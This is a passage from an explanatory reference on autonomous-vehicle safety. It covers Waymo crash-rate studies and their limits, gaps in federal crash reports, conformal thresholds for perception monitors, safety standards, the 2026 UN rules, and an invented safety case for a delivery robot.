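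*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. Because Waymo had only 64 crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is wide, roughly 60% to 76%, and it doesn't include any uncertainty in the researchers' judgements.

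According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure is based on few crashes. The smaller reduction in San Francisco may partly reflect the comparison group, which included drivers from the whole urbanised area, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in its densest part.

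### How well the comparison holds up

Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of self-driving safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends Waymo's figures but quotes a concession that they would be more credible if they came from someone else. The IIHS study partly addresses this criticism, but it still relies on Waymo's own mileage data and the operators' crash descriptions.

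Another objection is that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there are fewer people in its cars to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect using driverless crashes from several companies. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was injured in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of those in which the driverless car had passengers, and 66% of crashes involving human drivers.

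By a rough calculation from these numbers, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 72% if every Waymo had carried passengers and its injury rate had risen in the same proportion. Waymo also raises the human benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Removing that adjustment as well would leave a reduction of about 59%. Waymo adds that its airbag figures show a similar reduction, and that its cars' airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

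The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its injury claims were 90% lower than those of cars from 2018 to 2021, and 92% lower than those of all cars. The age of the vehicles therefore explains little of the difference. No similar comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

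It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that the cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. That is a higher rate than the US average of one death per 80 million miles. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as that average would have at least two deaths in the same distance 47% of the time, and a fleet half as dangerous would have them 19% of the time, so two crashes are weak evidence of how dangerous Waymo's cars are.

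Raifman's comparison also mixes units. A fatal collision between two cars counts once in the national number of deaths, but each company that owned one of the cars would count it in full. Waymo illustrates the difference with national figures for all police-reported crashes in 2022, which show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles, which would take another nine years at the fleet's recent pace, or less if the fleet keeps growing.

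The hub's results have two limits that matter especially for perception. They exclude freeways, where high speeds give a car the least time to recognise a mattress, and they include whatever help the cars received from remote staff. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should describe that help. Waymo replies that the German auditor TÜV SÜD found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice.

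### Why crash totals don't isolate perception

A crash rate depends on perception, planning, braking and the behaviour of other road users. A driverless car has no drunk driver and rarely speeds, so it could crash far less often than human drivers do and still fail to recognise objects that any person would.

Breaking the crashes down by type helps a little. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, and in most of them another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Jang found a similar imbalance across all companies. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them.

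This is relevant to false alarms as well as missed detections, because a car that brakes unnecessarily risks being hit from behind. Jang sees no sign of this, since driverless cars were stationary in 52% of these crashes and human-driven ones in 65%. That is weak evidence, because a car braking for a shadow may still be moving when the following car hits it. The 40% reduction per mile is stronger evidence, although it doesn't measure how often the cars brake unnecessarily.

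Single-vehicle crashes are the closest match to failures on unfamiliar objects, because they include collisions with poles, gates and debris. Waymo had 2 such crashes with injuries, while average drivers would have had 72. This is encouraging, but many human crashes of this type come from speeding, alcohol or falling asleep. The injury totals also don't include the collisions with gates and chains that led to Waymo's 2025 recall.

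Failures on debris would be especially hard to find in the totals. At the national rate of one debris-related crash per 60 million miles, average drivers would have four or five in 271 million miles, and probably fewer on city streets. Even a fleet that hit debris twice as often as people do would have only a handful more crashes.

Crash totals don't measure what a monitor contributed. If a Waymo avoids a crash, the detector may have worked, the monitor may have slowed the car, or the object may have been out of the way. Telling these cases apart would require a company to publish how many alarms its monitors raised per mile, how many were justified, and how many hazards raised no alarm and were found only later, when staff reviewed recordings.

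### Gaps in the federal crash reports

Public crash data for driverless cars comes mostly from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes, but not mileage, since 2021. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that other companies do not, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates.

The reports need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then excluded about a quarter of them because they weren't crashes, happened off public roads, or occurred while a person was driving. They consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

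Jang describes several further traps:

- Waymo reports the operator of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise, a company that has since closed, reported a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" gets almost only Waymo crashes.
- Companies tow their cars for reasons other than damage. In 791 crashes only the reporting company's car left on a tow truck, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.
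- The companies' written descriptions leave out facts recorded elsewhere on the form. In 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment, the language model that Jang used to read the descriptions judged the crash too minor to report to the police, because the text never mentioned the airbag.

The same language model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact areas showed that it was. Jang attributes this to the way operators word their accounts. Anyone who uses these accounts to find perception failures would face the same bias.

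In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor damage. This makes the reports easier to compare with police data, but counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The higher threshold may also exclude useful evidence about perception, because a light scrape against a bollard does little damage but can show that the car misjudged the bollard's position.

IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage. Its researchers also want crash reports to use the same injury scales as other federal crash databases. These changes would improve crash-rate estimates, but the reports still wouldn't record whether the car detected what it hit.

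### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Developers have to choose a monitor's alarm threshold before release, when crash statistics are not yet available. Conformal calibration sets a threshold that guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate, whatever kind of score the monitor uses.

The developer runs the monitor on *n* normal examples that it didn't train on and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a share *α*, the threshold is the score in position

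k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, this is the 990th score. If the next normal example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined list. It lands above the threshold in at most 10 of them, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%.

If the developer has recorded hazards, the method can limit misses instead of false alarms. With 99 hazards, setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest hazard score means the next hazard scores below it, and is missed, at most 5% of the time. A single threshold generally can't meet both limits, because lowering it to catch more hazards also flags more normal scenes.

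The guarantee applies to the average miss rate, so it can hold even if the system often misses hazards at night. Pooled DriveOSS scores can hide such misses too. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and with any one set of 99 hazards, the true miss rate would typically be between 2% and 9%.

Very low false alarm rates need very large calibration sets. If *n* + 1 is smaller than 1/*α*, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only threshold that guarantees the limit is one that never raises an alarm. A limit of one false alarm in 36 million frames therefore needs about 36 million calibration frames. Neighbouring video frames are too similar to count as separate examples, so a developer should calibrate on whole drives, for example by recording the highest score in each hour. With 999 one-hour drives, the threshold that limits false alarms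 to one hour in 1,000 is the highest score recorded in any of them, so a single unusual but normal hour sets the monitor's sensitivity.

The guarantee no longer holds when new data stop resembling the calibration data. If a developer calibrates in dry weather and fog raises the scores of normal scenes, the monitor may flag a third of them instead of 1%. A shift in the data can also make a monitor miss unsafe scenes, as when KGFP's fixed threshold accepted too many unsafe images in new styles.

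Developers can partly correct for a known shift. If foggy drives are ten times as common in a new city as in the calibration set, they can give those drives ten times the weight. This works only for conditions that the calibration set contains, so it can't help with a hazard that nobody has recorded.

Another version of the method adjusts the threshold during operation, lowering it after a miss and raising it after a false alarm, so that the long-run error rate approaches the target. The car can often identify a false alarm because it reaches the spot and detects no obstacle, but misses are much harder to identify. If a mattress lies in the next lane and neither the detector nor the monitor reacts, the car drives past without recording an error, and the threshold does not change.

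## Safety standards and safety cases

Developers and regulators have to decide whether a machine's test results and failure rates are good enough to release it. Safety standards describe the work and evidence they should expect. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

| Document | Current edition | Subject | Role for a monitor |
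|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Detect a fault, such as a frozen camera, in time |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards from a vehicle that works as designed | Catch scenes that the perception system can't handle |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Limit the harm from a network's remaining errors |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Support a claim and reveal when it stops being true |
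| EASA concept paper | Second, 2024 | Machine learning in aviation | Check that the system stays within its approved conditions |

### Faults and integrity levels

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure to the situation (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 is hardest to control). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development must be. The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

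Suppose a driverless car's camera freezes on a busy street. The hazard is rated ASIL D because the harm could be fatal (severity 3), such streets are common (exposure 4) and nobody can take over (controllability 3). If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, the controllability score would drop to 2 and the rating to ASIL C. A monitor that detects the frozen image fits the standard well, provided it acts within the fault-tolerant time interval.

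Henriksson's doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), reports that about two thirds of the software techniques in ISO 26262 at ASIL D, the standard's strictest safety level, either don't apply to machine learning or need adapting. One example is fault injection, in which engineers corrupt a value and check that the software handles the error. Corrupting one of a neural network's millions of parameters reveals little, and nobody can test every combination.

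### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur even when every component works as designed, such as a car not braking for a mattress on the motorway. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The mattress is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody thinks of it or a car encounters one. Once it is known, developers can test how the car responds and fix the problem.

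A monitor is one of the few safety measures that can work in a scenario nobody has identified in advance. But developers can test it only on scenarios they have thought of or recorded, so they have the least evidence about how it performs in unknown scenarios, where they need that evidence most.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data used to train and test it, the argument that it is safe, and checks during operation. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Before its publication, Henriksson objected that neither ISO 21448 nor the planned specification explained how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. A developer still has to choose and defend a figure such as a monitor's maximum miss rate.

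UL 4600 requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics the case must address, but it sets no pass mark for performance. An independent assessor checks the argument in the safety case. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds.

In its guidance, EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that the training data covers them, and monitor whether the system stays within them. The guidance applies only to systems that assist a person or work under a person's supervision. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work.

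### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, record safety data in the vehicle and monitor performance after deployment. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

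UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 are two versions of the same rules. Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Regulation No. 26 is a template for other countries, including the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of these countries decides whether to put the template into national law, and must give notice if it does not.

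*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by CTV News, quotes a UN official who expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. UN News expected them to take effect within about a month, but the later date fits Regulation 185 better because countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

The draft UN Regulation and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving both rely on a safety case instead of a fixed set of tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview of the drafts, describes the safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence that an authority reviews. The car must avoid collisions with "safety-relevant objects", which should include a mattress. This requirement is broader than the US automatic braking rule.

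The texts are still changing, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN working papers, reports that the working group foresees at least two rounds of amendments. The site also describes a British paper from September 2026 that found requirements with no matching assessment. Japan has asked for work on end-to-end systems, in which one network does everything from perception to decisions. Such a system may produce no separate list of objects, which would rule out monitors that compare that list with lidar.

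China's own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

### OOD detection across a system's life

Hodge and colleagues propose using OOD detection from the first specification onwards, not only as an alarm in the finished machine. Their method follows the stages of development:

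1. **Specification.** Engineers define the operational design domain (ODD) and set a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given detection rate. "A robust OOD detector" is not a requirement that anyone can test.
2. **Data.** The detector searches the training data for gaps, wrong labels and images from outside the ODD. Developers then collect more data or change the specification.
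3. **Training and verification.** The detector helps to find parts of the ODD where the network is unreliable. Independent testers can make its results part of the criteria for release.
4. **Deployment.** Engineers decide in advance what the machine does after each kind of alert, and who investigates the cause.
5. **Operation.** The detector flags single unfamiliar inputs and also tracks slow changes, such as crops growing around a farm robot. A lasting change can require developers to retrain both the network and the detector and to revise the safety case.

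The method uses the same detector for several purposes. In stage 2, a false alarm wastes a few seconds of an engineer's time, so a detector that is too unreliable to stop a car may still be good for finding gaps in a dataset. However, Hodge and colleagues based the proposal on a review of existing techniques and didn't test whether following all five stages makes a machine safer.

One review warns against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since unfamiliar inputs can be harmless. Few of the papers it covers report run times, and even fewer report the worst-case run time, which a safety case needs.

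### From a risk-coverage curve to a requirement

Henriksson's thesis uses the risk-coverage curve to connect a network's performance with functional safety requirements. A safety engineer sets the highest acceptable error rate, finds the point on the curve that meets it, and reads off the monitor's threshold and the share of inputs it will accept.

Suppose the error rate among accepted images must be at most 5%. In the invented test of 1,000 images from the start of this reference, the medium threshold fails with an error rate of 5.4%, while the low threshold passes with 3.9% but rejects 36.5% of the images. The fallback must therefore be safe for more than a third of the driving, and this needs its own requirement.

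This curve is more useful than an AUROC because it shows the trade-off in setting a stricter requirement. But it gives an error rate per image, while safety engineers work with dangerous failures per hour. In the example, 2.5% of all images are accepted errors, or 900 an hour at ten frames a second. ISO 26262's target for random hardware faults at ASIL D is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Most of the 900 errors would be harmless or would repeat the same mistake, but there is no standard formula for converting errors per image into dangerous failures per hour. The curve also changes if the mix of images encountered on the road differs from the test set.

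Henriksson and colleagues published the software and complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and includes an outlier detector. Few companies publish both. SMIRK's training data came from a simulator, so the safety case is more useful as an example of how to argue that a system is safe than as evidence of safety on real roads.

### A safety case for a delivery robot

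Delivery robots fall outside the new UN rules, although GlobalAutoRegs reports that expert groups see them as a possible future category. UL 4600 is a better starting point. This example uses an invented robot and invented test results. The robot carries parcels along pavements at up to 1.5 m/s, about walking pace. It stops if its lidar detects anything in the way, or if a learned monitor flags an unfamiliar object in the camera image.

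The claim is that on mapped pavements, in dry daylight and at up to 1.5 m/s, the robot hits an unknown obstacle at least 10 cm high no more than once in 10,000 hours.

If the robot meets one such obstacle every 10 hours, it will meet 1,000 in that time and can miss only one.

| Subclaim | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detects 999 of 1,000 unknown obstacles from at least 2.5 m | 3,000 staged encounters with no misses |
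| Alarm rate | At most one unnecessary stop per 10 hours | 20 unnecessary stops in 300 hours on real pavements |
| Response time | Stops within 1.8 m | Braking tests with a full load on the steepest permitted slope, and the longest processing time recorded |

The response-time subclaim is the easiest to support. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the founder of a company in this field, adds a safety margin to the usual stopping-distance formula for a warehouse robot. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking at 1.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.3 metres, the delivery robot needs 1.8 metres to stop: 0.75 metres travelled during the delay, 0.75 metres of braking and the 0.3-metre margin. Detection at 2.5 metres leaves 0.7 metres to spare, which a single frame that takes an extra half-second would use up.

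The alarm-rate subclaim narrowly holds. Twenty stops in 300 hours is one every 15 hours, and the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one every 10.3 hours. The subclaim belongs in a safety case because a robot that stops unnecessarily can end up stranded on a crossing.

Detection is the weakest part of the safety case. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but only if the encounters are independent. If the team tested 60 objects 50 times each, the test is closer to 60 trials than to 3,000, because a robot that misses an object once will probably miss it every time. The test then shows only that the robot misses fewer than about 5% of kinds of object. If it missed 5% of the obstacles it met, it would hit one every 200 hours, which is 50 times the claimed maximum rate.

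The team could test 3,000 different objects, or at least let outsiders choose the test objects, for example from records of what street cleaners pick up. Either would help more than repeating the same trials. The claim also covers only objects that stick up from the ground, so an open manhole needs its own subclaim.

### How much credit a learned monitor deserves

The robot's lidar does most of the work in this case. Engineers disagree about how much the learned monitor should count for.

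ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a strict requirement between two redundant parts, which it calls decomposition. For example, two independent components developed to ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement. Those who favor giving monitors credit in a safety case want to apply the same reasoning to a detector and its monitor. They argue that the monitor has a simpler task, because it only decides whether to trust an output, and that a false alarm usually leads to a safe stop. They also argue that refusing any credit would give engineers much less reason to add monitors. Henriksson's method suits this view, because it lets safety engineers allocate requirements to a network together with its outlier detector.

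Opponents reply that decomposition requires the monitor to be independent of the detector. A monitor that learned from the detector's training images has the same gaps, and one that uses the detector's internal features can fail when the detector does. Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", which are part of the network they check, from "wrappers", which are separate algorithms. Filters are efficient, but their performance depends closely on the network's. Wrappers can check the network independently, though many work with only one network. The review also cites a finding that two popular ways to estimate uncertainty, combining several networks and running one repeatedly with random parts switched off, are inadequate for most safety-critical operation. The review describes them as suitable for verification and for systems with low integrity requirements.

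In IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, each integrity level corresponds to a tenfold reduction in dangerous failures. A monitor would therefore have to catch nine in ten of the detector's dangerous errors to gain one level. The three monitors in the landing study caught just under half, which roughly halves the errors and is worth less than a third of a level on this logarithmic scale. The comparison is loose because assessors under both standards judge software mainly by how engineers developed it.

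The opponents have the stronger case on unknown objects, where gaps shared by the detector and the monitor matter most and test data is scarcest. The supporters have a good case on conditions that developers can list and reproduce, such as fog or a dirty lens, because a team can measure how many of the detector's misses the monitor catches and claim credit for that share.

Using different training data reduces the overlap but does not remove it. A visual foundation model is trained on different data, but that data may include the test objects, and buyers may not be able to find out what it contains. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a British paper on approving driving systems as separate units lists suppliers withholding information as a potential problem.

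Any credit should also lapse when developers retrain the detector. One study in Henriksson's thesis found that OOD detectors performed differently depending on the stage of training at which they were applied.

### Data collected after deployment

Operating data can be used to check the assumptions in a safety case as well as the machine's performance. The delivery robot's claim assumes that it meets one unknown obstacle every 10 hours. If the logs record one every hour, perhaps because the robot now works near a market, it can miss only 1 in 10,000 and still meet the claim, and the original tests are no longer enough to support that.

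Serious failures are too rare to give early warning, so developers also track their precursors. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two such indicators on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with 0.83. Both indicators measure risky driving in general, whereas an indicator for perception might count the objects per 1,000 hours that lidar found and the camera system missed.

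A slow robot can also carry a contact sensor, which records some misses that would go unnoticed if a car drove past the object. A bump without an earlier alarm means that both the lidar and the monitor missed the object. At 1.5 m/s, most of these bumps would do little harm.

Developers have to use data on missed objects without undermining the rest of the safety case. Adding every missed object to the training set fixes the detector's failures on those objects, but the team then needs different objects for the next test. The Netherlands has proposed that UN rules regulate AI through a company's management process, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. This would speed up fixes, but the company would decide whether a retrained detector needed new evidence that its monitor works.

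### Limits on speed, place and weather

Developers can also make a claim easier to support by narrowing it. If the delivery robot slows from 1.5 to 1 m/s, its stopping distance falls from 1.8 to 1.1 metres and its kinetic energy by more than half. It then has more time to detect an obstacle and does less harm if it fails to detect one. Hodge and colleagues note that safety engineers already reduce the ODD when they find conditions that the training data covers poorly, although this makes the machine less useful.

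Limits on speed, place and weather differ in how reliably a machine can obey them. A robot can measure its speed from its wheels and enforce a speed limit without its perception system. Limits on place depend on positioning and an up-to-date map. They can reduce the variety of objects the robot meets, but an unexpected object such as a mattress can still turn up on any pavement. Weather limits are harder to obey because the robot has to recognise that conditions have changed. A forecast or a rain sensor provides a partly independent check. If the camera has to detect fog that obscures its own view, the limit depends on the same kind of monitor that NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's cars.
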